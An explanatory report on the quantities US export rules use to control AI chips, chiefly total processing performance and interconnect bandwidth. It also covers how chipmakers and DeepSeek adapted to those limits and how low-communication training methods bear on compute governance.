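# Choosing the measured quantity in hardware-based AI rules

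## What does a rule on AI hardware measure?

Rules on AI hardware limit who may buy, export or use the chips that train and run AI models. US export control is the most developed example. It requires sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries, and the government can refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, first restricted advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to the 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

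To regulate powerful AI chips, BIS has to pick a quantity, such as operations per second, and set a limit on it. An agency can change a limit fairly easily. The choice of quantity has longer-lasting effects, because chipmakers plan products around it and each quantity describes a different part of the machine.

### The parts of an AI chip

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies the input by these numbers and adds up the results. Training, which finds good values for the parameters, consists mainly of the same arithmetic but requires much more of it. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first made to draw images in games, suit this work because they do thousands of small calculations at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market, and its H100, announced in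 2022, is a convenient reference chip. The figures below are for the SXM version, which is used in servers of four or eight chips.

The chip's basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count this as two operations. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre chips have contained tensor cores, circuits that do many of these steps at once. Each first-generation core performed 64 multiply-accumulates per tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The H100 has 528 tensor cores of a later, larger design, according to Nvidia (2022), and at 16-bit precision their combined peak is about 989 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's product page gives 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes that at least half the numbers in one of the grids being multiplied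 are zeros, which the chip can skip. Both figures are theoretical maximums, and real programs often fall short of them.

"16-bit" means that each number is stored in 16 binary digits, or bits. More bits allow more precision. Scientific simulation often needs 64, but AI models can work with far fewer, and the newest Nvidia chips support 4. Halving the number of bits halves the storage and usually doubles the speed, so the H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without skipping zeros. A speed in operations per second therefore means little without the bit length. BIS multiplies the two to get a measure it calls total processing performance (TPP), which for the H100 is 15,824 at both 16 and 8 bits.

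All these circuits sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp, and holds 80 billion transistors. Manufacturing equipment cannot print a die much bigger than that, so Nvidia builds its newer flagship chips from more than one die. Die area matters to a regulator because a more advanced factory and a better design fit more computing into each square millimetre. TPP divided by die area is called performance density, and the H100's is about 19.4.

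The parameters do not fit on the die, so they are stored in memory beside it. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. Together they hold 80 gigabytes, and the chip can read or write 3.35 terabytes per second, a rate called the memory bandwidth. In the time the H100 takes to fetch a single 16-bit number, its tensor cores could perform nearly 600 operations. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle some of the time unless the program reuses each number several hundred times after it arrives.

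Engineers also split the work of large models across hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results as they go. The H100 does this mainly over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. PCIe, a standard connection to the rest of the server, adds another 128. The chip's interconnect bandwidth is the total, 1,028 gigabytes per second, which is less than a third of its memory bandwidth.

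### Why the law needs a number

A regulator could instead publish a list of forbidden products. The US government began with something close to that. In late August 2022, it sent Nvidia and AMD individual notices limiting their exports, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The general rule followed on October 7.

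A list of named chips takes a long time to write and soon goes out of date. Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, and they count more than a hundred products in one design generation, Ampere, including laptop and desktop versions. A single name can also be ambiguous. Nvidia has offered the H100 with 132 active processor groups and with 114, and in another version with NVLink at 600 gigabytes per second. A company can alter or rename a chip faster than an agency can amend a regulation, and no list can include chips that nobody has designed yet. When BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) mentioned Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X only as examples and based the legal test on two numbers.

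A rule could also be based on intended use, since use is what worries the government. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. But nobody can tell what a chip will be used for by inspecting it at the border. The same H100 can train a language model, compare DNA sequences or run a climate simulation, and Nvidia advertises it for all three. Export controls rely on somebody being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and to detect resale through third countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

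BIS still uses purpose in some of its rules. Its 2023 rule treats chips "designed or marketed" for data centres more strictly than others, and the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that decides which products or posts to show a customer. To enforce that exemption, an official has to know what someone else's data centre is running. A number is a property of the chip, so the maker can calculate it before offering the chip for sale and a laboratory can check it.

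### Four tests for a quantity

A chip's data sheet lists dozens of numbers, and most would be a poor basis for a rule. The first test of a quantity is whether it tracks what the chip can do with AI models. Speed at 64-bit arithmetic is a respectable measure that fails this test. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed in Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100 and then declined, while 16-bit speed kept climbing, because Nvidia now devotes chip area to the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A limit on 64-bit speed would rank Nvidia's 2025 flagship, the B300, below the H100. Even a quantity that matters to AI, such as 16-bit speed, may matter less over time. In the same data, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years, so memory bandwidth limits more programs with each new generation.

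A rule should also measure a quantity that engineers can't lower without making the chip worse at AI. Many measures weaken in this respect once they are law. Before a rule exists, the main numbers on a data sheet tend to rise together because customers want all of them. Between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and the H100, 16-bit speed roughly tripled, memory bandwidth nearly doubled and NVLink became 50% faster, so a regulator in 2022 could have ranked the two chips correctly by any of the three. A legal limit on one number gives engineers a reason to hold it down and leave the rest alone, and that number is then no longer a good guide to the others. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Nvidia soon answered the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which used essentially the same silicon with slower links, and BIS came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

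The more easily engineers can lower the measured quantity without reducing what buyers want, the weaker the measure becomes. If the only way to get under a limit is to sell a chip that does less useful arithmetic, the redesign complies with the rule as intended. Buyers can also respond by ordering more chips that each fall below the limit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University thinks concern about this probably led BIS to adopt the lower TPP limit in 2023. No measure of a single chip can fully address this problem.

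Someone also has to be able to check the number, and the obvious place to do it is the foundry, the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. CSET's analysis of the 2023 rule reported that foundries had no technology for screening incoming design files for TPP or performance density, and mostly relied on what their customers told them. BIS gave them a cruder warning sign. A foundry must investigate if a product will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would trigger an investigation.

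A chip's rating can also depend on when it is measured. The full H100 die has 144 processor groups, but the finished SXM product uses 132, so a bare die may rate higher than the chip that reaches a customer. Outsiders have more trouble getting the figures they need. CSET could not find the die area of some of the chips it examined, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some values because Nvidia's public documents on recent designs are less detailed than they used to be. For the sales to China that it may now allow, BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the exporter's figures before each shipment, though the laboratory may test only a sample of the batch.

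Complicated measures are harder to check and obey. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but then simplified the calculation in 3A090, the entry in the US control list that defines which advanced chips need an export licence.

Finally, the measured quantity should not cover ordinary products. This is difficult with GPUs because gaming cards and data-centre chips often share a design. According to CSET, the lower TPP limit of 2023 would on its own have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. BIS added performance density and the data-centre criterion to exclude them, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, still needed an expedited licence for export to China. A member of Congress also passed on a constituent's warning that broad controls would shut basic American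 products out of foreign markets and leave those markets to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern.

No quantity is likely to do well on all four tests, because the tests conflict. A low limit makes it harder to use many weaker chips instead, but it also covers more harmless products. Extra criteria can exempt those products, but a foundry or an official must verify each one.

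### The quantities in US rules since 2022

BIS has changed its choice of quantity several times. Its latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and applies to computing power that data centres supply to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It measures the combined TPP of many chips, in one data centre or in several that operate as a linked whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

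Later rules have mostly added to the earlier ones, though BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from 3A090 in October 2023. TPP and performance density still define the processors in that entry, so they determine which chips the November 2026 rule covers. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added a limit for high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. The April 2025 entry refers to letters BIS sent to individual companies rather than to a published rule; Nvidia disclosed the terms of its letter in a securities filing. The table omits the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, because BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

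| Date | Quantities used |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Operations per second times bit length (later named TPP); interconnect bandwidth |
| October 2023 | TPP; performance density |
| December 2024 | Memory bandwidth per square millimetre of high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 (company letters) | Memory bandwidth; interconnect bandwidth |
| January 2026 | TPP; total DRAM bandwidth (the legal measure of memory bandwidth); aggregate TPP of shipments |
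| November 2026 | Aggregate TPP of a data centre or linked data centres |

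## How is total processing performance calculated, and what does it leave out?

BIS first used this quantity, without naming it, in October 2022. The original 3A090 multiplied bit length by TOPS (trillions of operations per second) and set the limit at 4,800. But "operation" had no agreed meaning. BIS counted everything from multiplication to the manipulation of single bits. For circuits that do not run ordinary machine instructions, it counted 2N − 1 operations for each output computed from N inputs. By BIS's method, a multiply-accumulate unit performs three operations, or five if the running total counts as an input, while the industry counts two.

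The bit length was also uncertain. BIS defined it as the highest bit length of any input or output. But tensor cores can multiply 16-bit numbers and return the result in 32 bits, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, so two careful people could have given the same chip ratings that differed by a factor of two. Several companies told BIS that the calculation was unclear, and BIS agreed. It considered writing a practitioner's guide but instead rewrote the calculation with the help of a technical advisory committee, introducing TPP in October 2023.

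### The formula

The definition, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Total processing performance is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could perform each second at its theoretical peak. One multiply-accumulate computes D = A × B + C. The 2 converts multiply-accumulates into operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed the maker advertises. The bit length is that of A or B, whichever is longer, and the length of C and D no longer matters. The H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

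Many chips support several bit lengths, and the exporter has to calculate the TPP for each and use the highest. The H100's TPP is the same at 16 and 8 bits, but at 64 bits Nvidia advertises only 67 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of 4,288. If exporters could choose the bit length, they could use 64 bits and the H100 would fall below the 4,800 limit.

BIS counts only dense arithmetic, so TPP leaves out the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for data with enough zeros to skip. A designer can therefore add zero-skipping, which speeds up some AI programs, without raising a chip's TPP.

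Finally, the exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the integrated circuit. BIS describes 3A090 as a control on the performance of a single chip, but US export regulations define "integrated circuit" so broadly that the term can include several packages bonded to one circuit board. CSET concludes that exporters should take the sum at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board. On that reading, four chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, mounted on one board, have a combined TPP of 6,000. Dividing a large processor into small dies and packaging them together therefore does not lower its TPP.

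### Worked values and the origin of the 4,800 limit

The table applies the formula to five chips, using the makers' peak dense speeds. The figures for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X come from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*.

| Chip | Peak dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
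| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 660 | 8 | 5,280 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 16 | 20,800 |

The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, and their ratings differ only through rounding. Most mistakes in calculating TPP involve sparsity, which means skipping zeros. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives a dense figure of 312 trillion and a sparse figure of 624 trillion. Using the sparse figure would give a TPP of 9,984, double the correct value. Some press articles make the opposite mistake by halving the H100's figure, which is already dense, and get a TPP of about 7,900. Rounding starts to matter when a chip is close to a limit. AMD's figure for the MI325X is 1,307.4 trillion, which makes its TPP 20,918, just under the limit of 21,000 in the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted for some sales to China.

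The original limit of 4,800 is about 4% below the A100's score. In 2022, BIS illustrated the limit as 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16, and the A100 performs 624 trillion and 312 trillion. BIS did not explain the number in the entry, but it also limited the transfer rate between chips to 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the speed of the A100's NVLink. BIS very likely had the A100 in mind when it chose both limits. It appears to have chosen the 2026 limit of 21,000 to allow a particular chip instead, since that is just above the score of the MI325X, one of the two chips that BIS named as possible exports.

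Exporters calculate TPP themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) tells companies using the expedited licence to state the chip's TPP and attach a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed it. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips, saying that its decision also depends on the buyer, the use and the quantity.

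### What multiplying by bit length assumes

Multiplying by bit length treats one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones. This suits hardware whose speed doubles each time the bit length halves. On such a chip the TPP is the same at every bit length, so neither the maker nor the regulator can change the rating by picking a different bit length.

This also means a new number format can make a chip more useful without changing its TPP. If Nvidia had given the H100 a 4-bit mode at twice its 8-bit speed, anyone whose model worked in 4 bits could have run it up to twice as fast, but the chip's TPP would still have been 15,824.

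Chips can depart from the doubling pattern. The circuitry needed to multiply two whole numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a designer can make short formats disproportionately fast, as Nvidia did with the B300. By Nvidia's published figures, the fastest version performs about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, three times as many. Its TPP is 40,000 when calculated at 8 bits, about 2.5 times the H200's, and 60,000 at 4 bits, or 3.8 times the H200's. For the somewhat slower B300 in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, the ratios are about 2.3 and 3.4.

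The legal rating is the higher of the two, because exporters must use the best result over all bit lengths. Whether that is fair depends on the buyer, since a developer who trains a model in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic gets the smaller lead, and only someone who can use 4-bit numbers gets the larger. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips under the relaxed policy at 3.54 times, which is in line with the 4-bit comparison and well above the 8-bit one.

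The same researchers object to measures of progress that mix bit lengths. Their example is "Huang's law", a claim about the pace of GPU improvement, named after Nvidia's chief executive and based on comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. They calculate that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, even though shorter numbers can do less. TPP is much less affected by this problem because it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, though the B300 still gets an extra 50%.

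That extra 50% would also be easy to remove. If Nvidia slowed the B300's 4-bit mode to twice the 8-bit speed, the TPP would drop by a third, to 40,000, and programs using 8 or 16 bits would run exactly as before. The B300 would still be far above every current limit, but the same change would bring a chip that started at 30,000 below 21,000.

### Memory, links, software and achieved speed

TPP leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and it reads that memory at 4.8 terabytes per second rather than 3.35. A model too large for one H100 may therefore fit on one H200, and a program limited by memory bandwidth can run up to 43% faster. Similarly, the A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the A100 and H100, despite their slower links.

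BIS's January 2026 policy fills one of these gaps by also requiring a chip's total DRAM bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to Tom's Hardware, the American laboratory that examines each shipment must also confirm the declared interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor.

TPP also leaves out software, which is harder to put into any formula. Nvidia's chips come with libraries that its engineers have tuned for AI over many years, while a new competitor's chip with identical arithmetic units may have very little software. The two chips would have the same TPP even if the second needed months of programming before it could do anything useful.

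TPP is also a theoretical peak. Exporters must use the chip's maximum theoretical speed, which BIS assumes is the highest figure the maker claims in its literature. CSET listed the assumptions behind this kind of peak in a separate study of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary computers. They are that the chip has adequate cooling, every number is already in the small stores inside the processor, memory never causes a delay, and no calculation has to wait for another's result.

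The peak is still a reasonable choice because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet. It also avoids the need to agree on a test program, which makers would then tune their chips to run slowly or quickly as it suited them. However, a badly balanced chip, whose arithmetic units are usually short of data, gets the same rating as a well-balanced chip with the same peak. TPP is also awkward to confirm in a laboratory. If the laboratory times a program, the result will be below the theoretical peak, so it also needs to know how many units are active and how fast the chip's clock runs.

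The 2022 entry had a separate calculation for analog circuits, which compute with continuous signals instead of binary digits, and it counted each of their operations as 8 bits. The current entry applies to chips with digital processing units, so a purely analog AI chip would have no TPP.

### Circuits that the maker has switched off

Makers often disable parts of a chip before selling it, either to make use of dies with defects or to offer a cheaper version. They can blow tiny fuses in the silicon, which is permanent, or change the low-level software that controls the chip (its firmware or microcode), which somebody may be able to undo. According to CSET, Intel disabled one set of instructions on its 2021 Alder Lake processors through microcode and later fused it off.

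BIS's definition of TPP could be read as either including or excluding circuits that are present but disabled. The "maximum value theoretically possible" might include everything on the silicon, but BIS assumes that this value equals the maker's advertised speed, which suggests counting only what is enabled in the product as sold. In 2022 BIS applied the transfer-rate limit to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a certain speed, so a slowed link that the buyer could speed up again would still have counted. It used no such wording for processing speed. The current technical notes do not mention fuses or firmware.

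In practice, the industry leaves disabled circuits out of the calculation. CSET lists six Nvidia products, including the H20 and the RTX 4090D, that the company created by disabling computation cores or links, and Intel did the same with China versions of its Gaudi chips. BIS responded to the A800 and H800 by changing the limits, and it did not argue that those chips had exceeded the old ones. That makes it fairly safe to leave out fused-off circuits. It is less clear whether speed blocked by a firmware lock can be left out. If a buyer can remove the lock, the unlocked speed is plainly theoretically possible, and BIS should say that it counts.

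Field-programmable chips raise a similar problem because the buyer configures the circuits after purchase. One commenter pointed out to BIS that these chips can't calculate until someone configures them. BIS still includes them in 3A090, so their rating depends on whichever configuration the maker advertises.

Factories have to use a different test. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest part of 3A090. It can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer attests to the chip's TPP and performance density, or if the foundry or an approved packager attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chips without high-bandwidth memory get a higher ceiling from 2027. A quick way to estimate the count is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the factory's process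 can fit in each square millimetre. That estimate includes circuits the maker will later switch off, so a heavily cut-down chip can have a low TPP and still face the presumption.

### Ordinary processors near the limit

BIS's list of chip types in 3A090 includes GPUs, neural processors and several others, but not CPUs. BIS did name CPUs in a separate, much weaker control in the same 2022 rule, which covers chips performing 8 trillion operations per second or more at any bit length. CSET infers that BIS either did not mean 3A090 to cover CPUs or did not expect them to reach its thresholds for years. But the list only gives examples, and 3A090 covers any chip with digital processing units if the chip meets the thresholds.

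CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs, and found four processors that may need a full licence for export to China: three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy and Tesla's D1. Another 13, all Intel Xeon chips for data centres, appeared to need an expedited licence. The Xeons are stronger evidence that the licensing rules reach ordinary processors, because Tesla designed the D1 for AI training and the Prodigy ratings rest on speeds that Tachyum itself reported.

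CPUs are approaching the limit because designers have been adding circuits that multiply grids of numbers, as tensor cores do. Running a model on a CPU avoids the delay of sending data to a separate AI chip, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer, and the software is easier to write. Alibaba's cloud business advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia GPUs with them for some applications. CSET knew of little use of CPUs for training.

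CPU makers seldom publish a figure in trillions of operations per second, so CSET calculated one by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock tick by the number of cores and the clock speed. The result depends on which clock speed is used, because a CPU has a guaranteed base speed and a higher boost speed. For example, a 64-core processor that performs 2,048 8-bit operations per core per tick has a TPP of about 2,100 at 2 billion ticks per second and about 3,150 at 3 billion. One of the lower limits that BIS added in 2023 is 2,400, for data-centre chips with a moderate performance density. Whether this processor needs an export licence could therefore depend on which speed is used, and BIS had not specified that when CSET wrote. CSET used the boost speed for all cores running together where Intel or AMD published one, and the base speed otherwise.

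CSET did not recommend for or against exempting CPUs. An exemption would give China more chips for running AI models, and could free its scarce AI chips for training new ones. Without an exemption, CSET expected Intel and AMD to keep selling CPUs there with the matrix-multiplication circuits disabled, while some Chinese buyers switched to domestic suppliers such as Loongson. Intel had a lot to lose, since 27% of its 2023 revenue came from China. TPP is no basis for this decision, because a CPU and a GPU with the same arithmetic speed get the same rating regardless of their use.

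## What does a limit on the bandwidth between chips achieve?

TPP measures the performance of one chip, but no single chip can train a large language model. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the chips used in training stored five numbers for each parameter: a precise 32-bit copy, a rougher 8-bit working copy, a 32-bit correction and two 16-bit running averages. These take up 13 bytes per parameter, or about 8.7 terabytes in total, which would fill the memory of 109 H100s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), so one chip would have needed more than 300 years.

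Developers divide training among many chips, and if the links between the chips are slow, the chips spend time waiting. A regulator who limits the bandwidth of these links can let a buyer have fast chips but make it hard to combine them into one large machine. How well the limit works depends on how the developer divides the training.

### How chips share the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and reads a different part of the training data. At the end of every step, the groups average their corrections, one number for each parameter. This is a lot of data, but a step in a large run can take many seconds (about 20 for V3).

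Tensor parallelism splits each large multiplication among several chips. Every chip works on every layer of the model, and the chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer before any of them can continue. V3 has 61 layers, so each step would require hundreds of exchanges. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where NVLink connects the chips.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip passes on only the output of its last layer, so little data moves between chips, but some chips sit idle while the line fills and empties.

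Expert parallelism suits models like V3, in which most layers contain many alternative blocks called experts. V3 has 256 of these in each of those layers and picks eight for each token (a word or part of a word). Every token also uses one additional shared expert. The experts sit on different chips, so in each of those layers the chips send tokens to one another and then send the results back.

Slow links do the most harm to tensor and expert parallelism, because the chips exchange data in layer after layer. Very slow links can also make data parallelism impractical. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) calculates that if home internet connections uploading at 60 megabits per second linked the copies of a model the size of V3, each exchange of corrections would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

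### The two-part test of October 2022

Under the original 3A090, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the 4,800 limit on performance and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the transfer rate as the total over all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding connections to volatile memory such as HBM. The total included NVLink and PCIe.

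The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid it by lowering either number, and would naturally choose the one that buyers would miss less. Nvidia would have had to remove 70% of the H100's performance to get it below 4,800. Getting its transfer rate of 1,028 gigabytes per second below 600 required a cut of only 42%, and didn't slow the arithmetic that AI models use. For the H800, Nvidia reduced the speed of NVLink from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, which brought the total to 528 with the H100's PCIe connection included.

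BIS could have closed this gap by requiring a licence for any chip that reached either limit. The same rule uses such a test in a much weaker control, which covers chips that reach either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second. In the strict control, though, an either-or test would have covered network switches, which move enormous amounts of data but do almost no AI arithmetic, and gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 exceeds the 4,800 limit, but the link condition kept it out of the 2022 control because the card has no NVLink and its PCIe connection is far slower than 600 gigabytes per second.

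The limit on bandwidth between chips separated data-centre chips from gaming cards fairly well, but it was a poor way to limit training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore dropped it in October 2023 and kept 4,800 as a limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone. BIS explained that chips below the 2022 parameters were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The H800 then needed a licence however slow its links were, and the RTX 4090 also came under the control.

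### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slower links

DeepSeek later supplied the best public evidence on whether BIS was right. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight, and its engineers described the hardware in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Within a server, NVLink carried 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 160 of it achievable. Between servers, each chip had its own 50-gigabyte-per-second network card for InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. Zhao and colleagues describe these cards as compensation for the slower NVLink. The cards connect to the chip through PCIe, and the 2022 limit left enough bandwidth for that connection, so in practice the rule slowed the links inside each server but not the network between servers.

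DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism because the reduced NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient. The company divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Each chip has more to store without tensor parallelism, so the engineers discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which they report added little arithmetic. They also moved a running average of the parameters to the CPUs' memory.

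The second change was to the model itself. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, because its eight experts could otherwise have been on eight different servers, requiring eight trips over InfiniBand. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. The software first picks the four servers with the highest-scoring experts, so a token cannot always use the eight experts that suit it best.

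Even with this limit, moving tokens between experts took about as long as the arithmetic. Doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting roughly half the time. DeepSeek therefore wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that computes on one batch of tokens while another is in transit. The *Technical Report* says that this could hide the communication time completely. DualPipe needs two copies of the parameters, though *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* notes that later work removed the need for the second. DualPipe also used 20 of the 132 processor groups on each chip to move data, which left those groups' tensor cores idle.

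DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic. It returned the results in 16 bits because they needed more accuracy. The engineers tried a custom number format to shrink the traffic further, but dropped it because converting to and from it could increase communication overhead by 50% to 100%.

The cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. Each step took 19.9 seconds, including about two seconds when the pipeline was filling or emptying. The chips averaged 432 trillion operations per second, or 44% of their 16-bit peak. That percentage slightly overstates how fully the chips were used, since much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

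None of these figures isolates the effect of the slower NVLink, because that would require a comparison with the same run on H100s. The largest visible loss is the 20 processor groups, which are 15% of the chip. A developer could make up for them by buying 18% more chips. That suggests a rough upper bound on this loss, since H100s would also have needed some of those groups to manage traffic between servers. The cost of the engineering time is harder to estimate, but DeepSeek paid for it once and then published its communication software for others to use.

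So BIS's judgement that such chips were nearly comparable for training looks right, at least at V3's scale. Slower links might matter more in much larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will limit runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, some 6,000 times V3's total, and slower links would presumably lower that threshold. The shortage of chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than the slow links did. Zhao and colleagues say that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

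Slow links may do more harm after training. When V3 writes an answer, it has to send each new token's data to experts in one layer after another before it can start on the next token. Zhao and colleagues calculated the theoretical maximum speed for a system with one expert on each chip. With InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second, sending the data to the experts and back takes about 121 microseconds per layer. Handling two batches in alternation doubles that, which over 61 layers comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second. With Nvidia's newer 72-chip system, whose links carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that a strict link limit could considerably slow a large mixture-of-experts model's answers, including the long chains of reasoning that recent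 models write.

### Training with very little communication

DeepSeek still had a fast network between its servers, but other researchers have been testing how well models can be trained without one. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips keeps a full copy of the model, as in ordinary data parallelism, but trains alone for many steps. The groups then average the changes to their parameters and apply the average to a shared model, from which they all start again. Synchronising every 500 steps reduces the traffic about 500-fold, and Epoch AI reports that the original experiments found only a small loss in performance.

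Later versions need even less bandwidth. Groups of chips can send their changes to the model as 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, or send only the largest changes and hold the rest for the next round. In Streaming DiLoCo, the groups synchronise one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels.

Models trained over the internet have grown quickly. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 this way, synchronising every 100 steps. Each group of chips computed for about 38 minutes, then exchanged data for seven minutes. Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters, followed in 2026. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, that the developers compressed the traffic 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the model matched Meta's Llama-2-70B. But Llama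 2 dates from 2023, and training Covenant-72B took about a seventh as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3.

The main loss comes from averaging. Copies trained separately become different, and the average of two good models may be worse than either. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that a developer using eight groups instead of one needs 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. If the pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much as one. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites work in which DiLoCo equalled or beat ordinary data parallelism on the same computing budget, though it also treats the quality of the averaging as the method's main weakness.

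Large companies have their own reasons to develop these methods. One is electricity, since few places can supply several gigawatts to a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Another is reliability, since one failure can stop every chip when they all have to keep in step. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets groups of chips run at their own pace and continues without any group that fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, ordinary training did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips, compared with 86% for a version with 16 independent groups. The paper reports that the resulting models did about as well on tests as models trained in the usual way. Douillard's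 *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) presents the method as a way to train across distant data centres with less bandwidth.

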